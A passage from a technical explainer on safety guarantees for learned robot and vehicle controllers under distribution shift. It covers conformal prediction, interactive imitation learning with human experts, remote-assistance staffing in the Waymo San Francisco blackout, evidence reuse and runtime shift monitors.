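This equals n/(1 + χ²), so the same distance that appears in the third bound also determines how much information the old tests lose.

The figure of 646 overstates the evidence from a record with no failures. By the rule of three, 646 tests without a failure would put the market failure rate p below 0.46%. But a robot that fails on 5% of wet floors would fail in at least 1% of market deliveries, and it has a 21% chance of passing all 30 wet tests. Reweighting can't correct this, because if no test failed, the estimate is zero under any weights.

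The tester can fill the gap with more wet tests. If the robot passes another 568, making 598 in total, the company can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1% in the market too. A robot that fails on 0.5% of wet floors, enough to make p 0.1% in the market, would have only a 5% chance of passing all 598. The 2,970 dry tests are already enough for the other 80% of deliveries. Adding only wet tests is valid only if nothing has changed except how often the floor is wet. A completely new random test would also cover ice and soap, but it would take 2,995 deliveries, about five times as many as the extra wet tests.

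### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the result of the next rollout instead of an upper limit on p. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's use for machines with learned components.

Suppose the robot's software predicts, before each delivery, how close the robot will come to a person. The tester makes K calibration runs and records each run's error, the predicted distance minus the actual distance. The tester chooses an allowed miss rate, α, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (K+1)(1−α), rounded up. If the next delivery comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K+1 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the chosen error is at least 1−α.

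With 99 runs and α at 5%, the tester takes the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.15 metres and the software predicts a distance of 0.7 metres, the robot will stay at least 0.55 metres away, with 95% guaranteed coverage. This requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but it needs at least (1−α)/α calibration runs, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

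The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so it differs from the confidence 1−δ in a claim about p. The actual coverage varies between sets of 99 runs, following a Beta(95, 5) distribution, and is below 91% for about one set in 20.

The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of situations changes. Suppose the tester calibrates on the 3,000 office deliveries, and every error on a wet floor is larger than every error on a dry one. The tester then sets the bound at the 2,851st smallest error, which comes from a dry floor. In the market, this bound would fail on every wet floor and on about 4% of dry ones, so the miss rate would be about 23% instead of 5%.

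Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration run by its density ratio. The next delivery also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If the next delivery is on a wet floor, the total weight is 3,000 + 20 = 3,020, and errors above the bound may have at most 5% of it, or 151. The infinite error and the six largest wet errors have a combined weight of 20 + 120 = 140. Adding the seventh-largest wet error would exceed 151, so that error is the bound.

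The same data can't give 99.9% coverage on a wet floor, because the infinite error alone has 0.66% of the weight and the method can leave out only 0.1%. The method also requires that the density ratios are correct and that the relation between situation and outcome hasn't changed.

### When only the size of the shift is known

Robust conformal prediction requires the tester to supply only an upper limit, d, on the distance between the two distributions, rather than their density ratios. For total variation distance, *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) raises the calibration level from 1−α to 1−α+d, with a small correction for the number of runs. This rule follows from the first transfer bound. If the chance of exceeding the chosen error is at most α−d in calibration, it is at most α in use.

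The rule works only if d is smaller than α. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when d reaches α, the required level reaches 100% and the bound on the error becomes infinite, so the guarantee is still true but rules out no error, however large. When d is smaller than α, the tester needs at least about (1−α+d)/(α−d) calibration runs, a number that grows without limit as d approaches α.

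Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The aircraft had to stay above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. Partway through each flight, a neural network predicted the rest of it, and the method put a lower bound on the safety margin. The calibration flights started at an average of 1,000 feet and 650 feet per second, and the test flights at an average of 998 feet and 651 feet per second. The standard deviations were 10 feet and 5 feet per second for both.

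The researchers estimated a total-variation distance of 0.129 from samples and set α at 20%, which makes the target coverage 80%. They ran the experiment 500 times, each with 700 calibration flights and 200 test flights. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target, and the robust version exceeded it. A second way of calculating the margin, which can also indicate which requirement is at risk, was conservative enough to reach 80% even without the robust correction.

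The exact distance between these two sets of starting conditions is about 0.112, so the estimate was slightly too high, which is the safe direction. The averages had moved by only a fifth of a standard deviation, but the estimated shift already used up more than half of the 20% allowance. With a coverage target of 90% or 95%, the same estimate would have made the guarantee empty. In the fish market, where d is 0.19, the method can't guarantee coverage of 81% or more.

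Some ways of building the bound require d to be even smaller. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) discusses an older method that divides α equally among the H time steps it predicts. A robust version of that method would need d to be below α/H, which is 4% for five steps and an α of 20%.

### Bounds on average cost

Total variation doesn't measure how far a situation has moved. If every flight started at exactly 1,000 feet in calibration and exactly 998 in use, d would be 1, the largest possible value, although the aircraft would probably behave almost identically. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, would be 2 feet.

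Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use this distance to bound a controller's average cost, such as how far it strays from its target and how much effort it uses. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the PAC-Bayes approach, training produces a probability distribution over controllers instead of a single one, and the guarantee applies to the average over that distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, the average cost in use is at most

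average cost in training + ρL + √(2σ²(KL + ln(n/δ))/(n−1)).

Here ρ is the largest Wasserstein distance the designer wants to allow for, and L is the controllers' average sensitivity, or how much the cost can change when the disturbances change by one unit. The last term accounts for having only n training runs. In it, σ² measures how much the cost varies between runs, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training moved the distribution over controllers from the one chosen beforehand.

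More training runs shrink the last term but leave ρL unchanged. The designer can still reduce ρL by choosing less sensitive controllers, and the training method does this automatically because it minimises the whole bound. Herceg and Antunes contrast this with earlier PAC-Bayes work, in which the penalty for a shift was the same constant for every controller.

Herceg and Antunes tested the bound on a simple simulated system with a position and a velocity, over ten time steps. With ρ, the allowance for the shift, set to 0.08, the bound held for every number of training runs they tried, while the ordinary bound, which ignores the shift, failed every time. The robust controllers also did better on the control objective under the new disturbances. The allowance was generous, since a typical set of training disturbances had a size of about 0.09. But they chose the new disturbances to lie within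 that allowance, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose ρ for a real machine.

The result is also hard to apply to failures because it requires a cost that changes gradually with the disturbances. A failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so L would be infinite. Herceg and Antunes calculate L explicitly only for linear systems with known equations, which excludes a neural network that steers from camera images.

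### Where the size of the shift comes from

Each of these guarantees depends on a number (d, M, χ² or ρ) that someone has to estimate or assume. If the real shift is larger than estimated or assumed, the guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation will not show this.

A log can be used to estimate the density ratio when only the mix of known situations has changed. If 20 of 100 logged market deliveries are on wet floors, the 95% interval for the wet share is about 13% to 29%, which puts the density-ratio bound on p between 1.3% and 2.9%. With 1,000 logged deliveries, the interval for the wet share narrows to about 18% to 23%. This works for one feature, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most of them will never appear in the log.

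When the relation between situation and outcome may have changed, estimating the size of the shift requires outcomes from the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues ran simulated drones under both the old and the new conditions, calculated the prediction errors, fitted a smooth curve to each set and measured the distance between the curves. But a tester with several hundred runs from the new conditions could calibrate ordinary conformal prediction on them and wouldn't need a limit on the shift.

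Claims about rare failures have the same problem. To show that d is below 0.001 for whole rollouts, including their outcomes, the company would have to rule out a robot that never fails in the office but fails in 0.1% of market deliveries. That takes at least 2,995 checked market deliveries without a failure, and those deliveries would support the claim about p without the office tests.

Zhao and colleagues accept that the size of the shift is often not known exactly in advance. They estimated it only to validate their method. In practice, they say, it serves as a parameter for making the method more robust, as is common in robust control, which designs for a chosen range of errors. Lindemann and colleagues also treat it as a quantity to estimate or a tuning parameter, and acknowledge that all the extensions of conformal prediction for distribution shift have limitations. For example, an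 adaptive version for conditions that keep drifting guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

This reply makes the guarantee conditional on the chosen margin, but a conditional guarantee can still be useful. Suppose the company can accept a failure probability of 1% in use. Its office tests put p below 0.1%, so it can tolerate a density ratio of up to 10, which means wet floors in up to 10% of deliveries. The company could write that limit into the operational design domain and withdraw the robot when the moisture sensor shows that the limit has been exceeded. A limit on d for whole rollouts is harder to use because no sensor measures d. An engineer who picks 0.05 instead of 0.15 may also have little evidence for either value.

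Some researchers try to limit the shift instead of estimating it. Gahlawat and colleagues add a feedback controller that corrects the machine's motion. It is designed to keep the distribution of the machine's states within a known Wasserstein distance of the distribution predicted by the designer's model. The design then sets a limit on the shift, but the guarantee covers only the machine's motion under their assumptions about its dynamics, not every new object or surface it may meet.

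Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, restrict a controller to states and actions that resemble its training data. A familiar action can lead to a state from which every further action is unfamiliar, so their model rates each action by the least familiar point the machine would reach afterwards, assuming the best possible choices from then on. If the model is correct, a machine that starts above a chosen level of familiarity can always stay above it.

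In practice, the model is learned from data and can be wrong. Kang and colleagues also note that staying close to the training data doesn't guarantee that a controller will make accurate decisions. A robot that followed this rule could turn back from an icy aisle but would still drive onto a soapy floor that looked like the wet floors in its training data.

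## When the controller asks a human

A robot can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, even if the floor and the weather stay the same. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot to imitate a person who steers it along the middle of the pavement. The recordings never show the robot with a wheel over the kerb, because the person never let that happen. If the robot drifts to the kerb, it has no example of how to get back, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

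Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a controller that picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, on a task with T steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the controller would make Tε mistakes per task on average. In the worst case the average can reach T²ε, because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step.

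For a 100-step road crossing and an ε of 0.1%, Tε is 0.1. But a robot that never recovers from its first mistake would spend an average of 4.9 steps off course. On a 200-step crossing it would average 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a kart-racing game by imitating a person's laps. Extra laps did not reduce its falls from the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the imitator learned from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. It often got stuck right up against obstacles because it had no example to follow there.

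### Having the expert correct the controller's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the missing examples by letting the controller make its mistakes:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first controller on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The controller drives, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those situations.
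4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the controller and return to step 2.

After N rounds, the engineers keep the controller that does best on a validation test. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions so a poor controller doesn't spend whole runs in situations that a better one would never reach.

If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the theorem says that at least one of the N controllers satisfies

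cost of controller ≤ cost of expert + uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the average error of the single controller that best fits the situations from all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With u at 3, T at 100 and both ε_N and ε at 0.1%, uTε_N is 0.3 and T²ε is 10. But if one wrong action can leave the robot where the expert can't recover, such as in a canal, u can be as large as T and the bound grows with T² again.

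The theorem has other conditions. The training loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point, which rules out most neural networks. Some controller in the family must also fit the expert's answers well, or ε_N will be large. With unlimited runs in each round, the guarantee requires on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With only a few runs per round, it requires on the order of u²T² log(1/δ) rounds, or hundreds of thousands in the example. The bound also compares the controller only with the expert, so it allows any failure that the expert would have caused.

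In practice, the controller needed far fewer rounds. In the kart game, the expert labelled one lap per round, or about 1,000 situations, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off that track.

The main drawback is that the expert has to label every situation the controller reaches, as those 15,000 labels show. Zhang and Cho (2016) add in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people label badly in this arrangement. A person who turns a steering wheel while the program drives gets no feedback from the car, and constant labeling is exhausting.

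### Rules for deciding when to ask

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the controller's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set limit. When the network predicts that it would, the expert takes over, and the method adds only those situations to the training data. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the limit was 0.05, and the difference exceeded it in about 22% of the initial examples.

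In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger used 70,000 labelled examples over three rounds, in addition to the initial demonstrations. That is about 39 minutes of driving at 30 steering decisions a second. The resulting controller completed its test laps without leaving the track or hitting another car. For ordinary DAgger, Zhang and Cho collected up to 390,000 situations per round but trained on a random selection of the same size as SafeDAgger's. That controller improved more slowly, so SafeDAgger chose more useful examples. It is less clear how many labels SafeDAgger saved, because a tester could make the random selection first and label only that. The expert was a program that knew the position of every car, so the experiment did not test labelling by tired or inconsistent people.

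*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks and lets them act only if they roughly agree with one another and their average action is close to the expert's. Checking only for closeness to the expert can be dangerous, because a poor controller sometimes matches the expert by chance in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. In tests on a simulated two-legged runner, the agreement condition gave a better controller for the same loss of performance during training.

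Training the runner took seven rounds of at most 100 steps, or up to 700 labels after the first demonstration. Menda and colleagues had the expert supply an action at every step and did not try to reduce the number of labels within a run. Their rule decides only whose action the robot carries out. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a successor for fast-moving systems, notes that this arrangement reduces the delay while a person decides what to do.

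The method assumes that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails where an expert must often pass close to danger, as the delivery robot does on a narrow pavement beside traffic.

Frequent handovers are inefficient because a person who takes over needs time to understand the scene. LazyDAgger reduces them by using two limits. According to *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), the person takes over when the error exceeds the first limit and hands back control only when it falls below a much lower one. In that paper's simulations, the second limit was a tenth of the first. ThriftyDAgger instead starts from an allowed rate of human intervention and adjusts its limits on unfamiliarity and risk to match.

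| Method | What triggers a request | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Every situation the controller reaches | About 15,000 for the kart |
| SafeDAgger | A second network predicts a large steering error | 70,000 in the racing simulator |
| EnsembleDAgger | The networks disagree, or differ from the expert | Up to 700 for the simulated runner |
| LazyDAgger | The error exceeds a limit, and the person stays in control until it is far lower | Depends on how long each takeover lasts |
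| ThriftyDAgger | Unfamiliarity or risk exceeds limits that fit the budget | Depends on the chosen budget |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these counts. A request budget also limits the human's work, but it may not cover every situation where the controller needs help. If a controller needs help 50 times a day and the budget allows 20 requests, it will handle the other 30 situations alone.

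### How many questions an unreliable expert must answer

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on the number of questions the controller asks an expert who sometimes answers wrongly. They define the margin as the difference in probability between the expert's two most likely answers. If a person would say "stop" 60% of the time and "go" 40% of the time, the margin is 0.2. The controller has to match a noiseless expert, who would always choose the most likely answer.

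The algorithm considers every model of the expert that fits the answers so far and requests another answer only when those models leave the best action uncertain. This extends selective sampling to tasks with many steps.

Regret is the total reward that the controller loses over all its runs, compared with the noiseless expert. For runs of T steps and any chosen margin γ, up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are

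regret ≤ T × (L + R/γ²)

questions ≤ T × (L + E × R/γ²).

L counts the moments across all runs when the noiseless expert would face a margin of γ or less. R measures how hard the expert's answers are to predict. For a finite family of models, R grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. If the noiseless expert never faces a margin below 0.2, L is zero for that γ, and neither bound grows with the number of runs, apart from logarithmic terms. If margins can be as small as 0.1, the terms with γ² become four times as large.

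L includes only situations that the noiseless expert would reach, so a human driver can be sure of the right action in ordinary traffic but unsure in a skid that only the controller would get into. Sekhari and colleagues consider this more realistic than DAgger's theory, which assumes that the expert answers confidently everywhere.

E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest series of situations in which the expert's answer to each one can't be reliably predicted from the earlier answers. This happens when some model in the family nearly matches the true expert on all the earlier situations but clearly differs on the new one. For linear models with k measurements, E is of order k, so a few answers are enough to predict the rest. If one of 1,000 cells may contain an exception and nothing indicates which, E is 1,000, because the last cell could still be the exception after 999 ordinary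 answers.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some such factor is unavoidable. Their lower bound covers single decisions between two actions and uses the star number instead of the eluder dimension. The star number is defined similarly, but each alternative model must match the true one on all the other situations, not just the earlier ones, so it is never larger than the eluder dimension. Any method that guarantees low regret must, on some problem, ask a number of questions proportional to the star number divided by the square of the margin. In one family of problems with a million decisions, a method that asks fewer than 1,000 questions has an expected regret of at least 1,000. The reason is the same as for the hidden cell.

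The case for asking a human is strongest when the expert is unreliable. For some tasks of T steps, a controller that learns only from recordings of a noisy expert needs on the order of 2^T recordings, or about a million for 20 steps, even if the margin is always above 0.25. Letting the controller ask the expert about the situations it reaches removes this exponential growth.

Sekhari and colleagues tried an approximate version on a standard simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart. It learned more slowly than DAgger but asked far fewer questions. The bounds don't fully cover that experiment, because the algorithm has to search all the models that fit, and nobody can do this exactly for neural networks.

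### An expert who changes behaviour

A change in the right answer doesn't make the networks in an ensemble disagree if the situations stay the same. Suppose the town starts requiring delivery robots to stop at every driveway. Networks trained on last year's recordings will all predict that the robot should keep going.

Zhao and colleagues tested this case with ConformalDAgger, which puts an interval around each action that the controller predicts. It adapts conformal prediction, which sets such intervals from past errors, to an expert who answers only some of the time. After each answer, the width q of the interval changes to

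q + (g/c)(e − α),

where e is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the allowed miss rate, g is a step size and c is the chance of getting an answer at that moment. With α at 10%, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it. The robot requests help when the interval becomes too wide.

In a simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal over 15 rounds, and the expert switched to a different goal in the sixth. In that round, the expert controlled about 60% of the steps under ConformalDAgger, up from about 20%. The share stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. SafeDAgger also used less expert help than ConformalDAgger, while LazyDAgger used more. After the switch, the expert's action fell outside ConformalDAgger's interval at most 40% of the time, compared with 100% for an interval based on the ensemble's disagreement. ConformalDAgger had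 little or no advantage when the expert never changed or when the arm started from a new position.

The researchers then had a real arm wipe a line off a whiteboard. The expert had demonstrated straight strokes 50 times and now switched to a zigzag. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger increased their requests only slightly. LazyDAgger's pattern of requests was similar to ConformalDAgger's, but not in every run, so it collected too few examples of the new stroke. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced the clearest zigzag.

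ConformalDAgger can detect a change only if it receives some answers that it didn't request, because the interval's width changes only when the expert answers. In these experiments, the expert intervened at random 20% of the time. A company that wanted to detect a new driveway rule this way would have to pay people to intervene even when the robot hadn't asked for help. The guarantee on the miss rate also holds only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. They measured how closely the robot followed the expert but did not measure safety.

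### The San Francisco blackout

In these experiments, an expert was available whenever the robot requested help. But a driverless fleet shares a small remote staff, and many cars can need help at the same time.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across major roads, police directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay home. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

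Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves and resumed service a day later.

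The 7,000 crossings share one city, one day and one cause, so they are not independent tests. The account also leaves out how many requests the cars sent, how many people were on duty and how long the cars waited.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith's post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested further explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Smith had also seen companies manage request queues badly, which can make delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Pictures showed Waymo cars blocking one another, so staff may have had to free particular cars first.

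### Why an average doesn't size the team

A short calculation shows how a team can be large enough on every ordinary day and still fail in a blackout. The inputs are all illustrative, not Waymo's figures.

Suppose 300 cars each send one request an hour, and a human agent takes 30 seconds on average to answer. The fleet then sends five requests a minute, enough to keep 2.5 agents busy. If requests arrive independently and answer times follow an exponential distribution, cars would wait an average of 42 seconds with three agents and under two seconds with five.

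In the blackout, each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in four of them. That adds three requests an hour per car, so the fleet would send 20 a minute if no car had to wait. Five agents can answer only ten a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the fleet, or 150 cars, is stopped and waiting. Each car then waits about 15 minutes.

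| Conditions | Agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3 | 42 seconds |
| Ordinary day | 5 | Under 2 seconds |
| Blackout | 5 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout | 13 | 3 seconds |
| Blackout, confirmation at one dark signal in 20 | 5 | 17 seconds |

Six hours of blackout would raise the fleet's yearly average only from 5.00 to 5.01 requests a minute. A manager who planned from that average would see no reason to hire more agents. The ordinary calculation works because requests from different cars are normally independent, but in a blackout all the extra requests have the same cause. The jam can also slow the agents down. If each answer took a minute instead of 30 seconds, 225 of the 300 cars would be standing still, for 45 minutes each.

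In Insurance Journal, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote staff in case of catastrophic failures. In the example, that means eight more agents who can start within minutes. Waymo announced a change similar to the last row of the table. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and would now send all its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars request fewer confirmations, people will check fewer of those crossings, so safety there will depend more on the software.

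## Checking again after the conditions or the software change

Waymo's update after the blackout changed how its cars cross dark junctions, so the 7,000 crossings are evidence about an older version of the software. A company has a similar problem when it takes an unchanged controller to a new city. It can start again from zero, which for a tolerance of 0.1% means another 2,995 deliveries without a failure. It can keep its whole record and run no new tests only if it is certain that the failure probability p hasn't risen.

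### How much an old record still counts

Between these extremes, the assessor may be fairly sure that the new conditions are no worse. In their 2020 study of driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, to cover this case. The assessor states a probability b that the new p is no higher than the old one. As before, c is the initial confidence that the old p met the developers' goal g, and ε is the tolerance. After m clean runs under the old conditions and n under the new ones, the confidence that the new p is below ε is at least A/(A + B + C), where

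A = (b + c − 1)(1−g)^(m+n)

B = (1−c)(1−ε)^(m+n)

C = (1−b)(1−ε)^n.

In case A, p meets the goal both before and after the change. In case B, p is just above the tolerance both times. In case C, p is practically zero before the change and just above the tolerance after it, so only runs made after the change provide evidence against this case.

The table applies the formula to the delivery robot and gives Zhao and colleagues' results for a car. In both examples, the assessor starts 90% confident that the old p meets the goal, and the old record has just raised confidence in the tolerance to 95%.

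| Confidence that the new conditions are no worse | Robot: new deliveries needed after 830 old ones | Car: new miles needed after 69 million old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | About 240 | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 2,190 | About 170 million |

With 1% doubt, the robot needs more than a quarter as many new tests as the old record contains. In the last row, it needs more than 830 deliveries, which is the number it would need from scratch if the assessor were 90% confident that it meets the goal in the new conditions. The formula doesn't include a direct belief of this kind about the new conditions. A longer old record can increase the number of new tests. With 10,000 clean old deliveries instead of 830, the number in the last row rises to about 2,990, because the longer record makes case C more plausible compared with case A.

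Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of reusing all of an old record or none of it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They cite this drop as a reason for 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Even with that confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The 90% figure is also hard to defend, because a controller might handle rain well and low sun badly. They leave a method for deriving the figure from the scenario data to future work.

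### When the right answer keeps changing

Some changes are gradual. As the delivery robot's tyres wear, its highest safe speed on wet leaves falls a little every day, so a label that was correct in March may be wrong in May. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies classifiers that have to follow such a change. It defines the drift rate, Δ, as the largest probability that the correct label for a random situation changes from one round to the next. For the robot, a round is one delivery.

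The learner must choose how many recent labels to keep. With m labels, the average label is about m/2 rounds old, so outdated labels add an error of about mΔ/2. The limited number of labels adds another error of about d/m, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a border the classifiers can fit. The table ignores constants and logarithms and assumes that d is 10 and Δ is one in a million.

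| Labels kept | Error from outdated labels | Error from too few labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 1.05% |
| 4,472 | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.45% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 1.05% |

The best window is about √(2d/Δ) labels, which gives an error of order √(dΔ). A fleet that labels 2,000 deliveries a day should discard each label after a little over two days. In practice, nobody knows Δ, but Hanneke and colleagues give a method that doesn't need it. The method extends the window back as long as some classifier in the family still fits the labels with few enough mistakes.

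This error has a floor that more days of testing can't lower. Hanneke and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for a rule with n separate edges that can each move, no method can guarantee an error below about √(nΔ)/7.4. That is 0.04% for ten edges and a Δ of one in a million. The same limit applies to flat borders and boxes with enough measurements. Because of the square root, a tolerance ten times tighter requires drift 100 times slower. Δ is the drift per labelled delivery, so the company can also lower the floor by labelling more deliveries per day. Ten times as many would lower it by a factor of about three.

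Active learning reduces the number of labels needed. For a fixed speed limit, about ten checks were enough. Under drift, the number of requests still grows in proportion to the number of deliveries, because the learner has to find the border repeatedly. The method works in batches of about √(d/Δ) situations. It starts each batch without the old labels and treats the drift within a batch as label noise.

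In general, the share of situations that need a label is of order θ√(dΔ), up to logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Because the correct rule changes over time, θ is the largest coefficient of any rule in the family. For flat borders and evenly spread situations, Hanneke and colleagues remove θ from the bound. In the example, √(dΔ) is 0.3%, or about six deliveries a day, but a logarithmic factor of 39 raises the share to 12%, before multiplying by an unknown constant. If the failures could lie in a narrow band anywhere, θ may be so large that the bound allows a label request for every delivery. These results also require a known Δ and an unchanging mix of situations, so they could cover worn tyres but not a move to the fish market.

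### Choosing what to label for a new place

Before moving a robot, a company may have labels from the old place, a log from somewhere else and only a few recordings from the new place. In *Active Learning under Label Shift*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) study this problem when classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. For example, unsafe situations might become more frequent without any new kind appearing.

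Under that assumption, the company can estimate the change without new labels. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of unsafe situations and 5% of safe ones, and it flags 13.5% of situations in the new town. If u is the unsafe share there, then 0.9u + 0.05(1−u) = 0.135, so u is 10%. If the share was 2% in the old town, each unsafe example gets a weight of 5 and each safe one a weight of about 0.92.

Large weights make the results noisy. The learner can instead select more situations of the rarer class, but it must choose them by predicted labels, which may be wrong. The paper combines the two by selecting a roughly balanced set and correcting the remaining difference with weights. With this approach, popular active learning methods needed up to 60% fewer labels on three image collections. Those tests involved no robots, and a new hazard such as crushed ice would break the assumption. If the mix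 of inputs changes instead, the existing guarantee for active learning requires knowing the density ratios in advance, according to the paper.

### Monitoring a controller in use

A company can also watch for changes after release. Most monitors observe the inputs, because labels arrive late or not at all. In the method of Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, the monitor calculates a number for each input, such as a classifier's uncertainty, and ranks it against a fixed reference sample. The rank r runs from 0 to 1 and averages about one half if nothing has changed. Like the sequential tests for comparing controllers, the monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score after each input by

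1 + κ(η(r − ½) − |η|e),

where η is a bet between −1 and 1, κ is a scaling constant and e allows for error in the reference sample. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs. For an α of 5%, the threshold is again 20. If there is also a 5% chance that the reference sample is misleading, the overall limit is 9.75%.

With 1,000 reference values, e is about 4 percentage points, so the method can't reliably detect a shift that moves the average rank by less than that. For larger shifts, the delay depends on how quickly new inputs raise the logarithm of the score, which has to grow by about ln(1/α) + ln(t), where t is the number of inputs before the shift. If each input adds 0.05 on average, the monitor needs about 212 inputs to detect a shift that comes after 2,000 normal inputs, and about 304 for one that comes after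 200,000. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid the ln(t) term. In tests on artificial data and corrupted images, where the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, their monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors.

Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) gives a bound in which one term grows with the inverse square of the shift's size, so halving the shift roughly quadruples that term.

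These guarantees assume that the inputs behave like a random sample while conditions stay the same. A system that keeps adapting itself may break this assumption even when nothing outside it changes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports that two standard change detectors raised an alarm in all 405 clean runs of such a system, even at very high thresholds.

An input monitor also can't detect the fish market's slippery soap if the soapy floor looks like an ordinary wet one. It may raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as new paint on the walls. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore proposes testing whether the error itself has risen significantly. This requires knowing the outcomes of deliveries, and rare failures provide little information. If p rises from 0.1% to 2%, a betting test designed for that change needs roughly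 100 checked deliveries to detect it. If p only doubles to 0.2%, a similar test needs about 8,000.

Robot monitors usually try to stop a single run before it fails. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on familiar images, and its error grows on unfamiliar ones. The second is the uncertainty of the robot's planned actions, which FIPER measures by sampling many possible plans and computing their entropy. It uses entropy instead of variance because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans, each with low uncertainty.

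FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds by conformal prediction from a few successful runs, so engineers don't have to cause any failures. Römer and colleagues report that it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods in five simulated and real environments.

Its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it applies only to successful runs like those used for calibration. The limit is per run, so a 5% limit would allow about 100 false alarms a day in a fleet that makes 2,000 deliveries a day. Requiring both signals keeps false alarms down but can miss a failure that affects only one of them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which detects failures as they happen rather than beforehand and raises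 an alarm if either of its two detectors does. Accepting an alarm from either detector covers more kinds of failure but can increase false alarms.

### Releasing a fleet in stages

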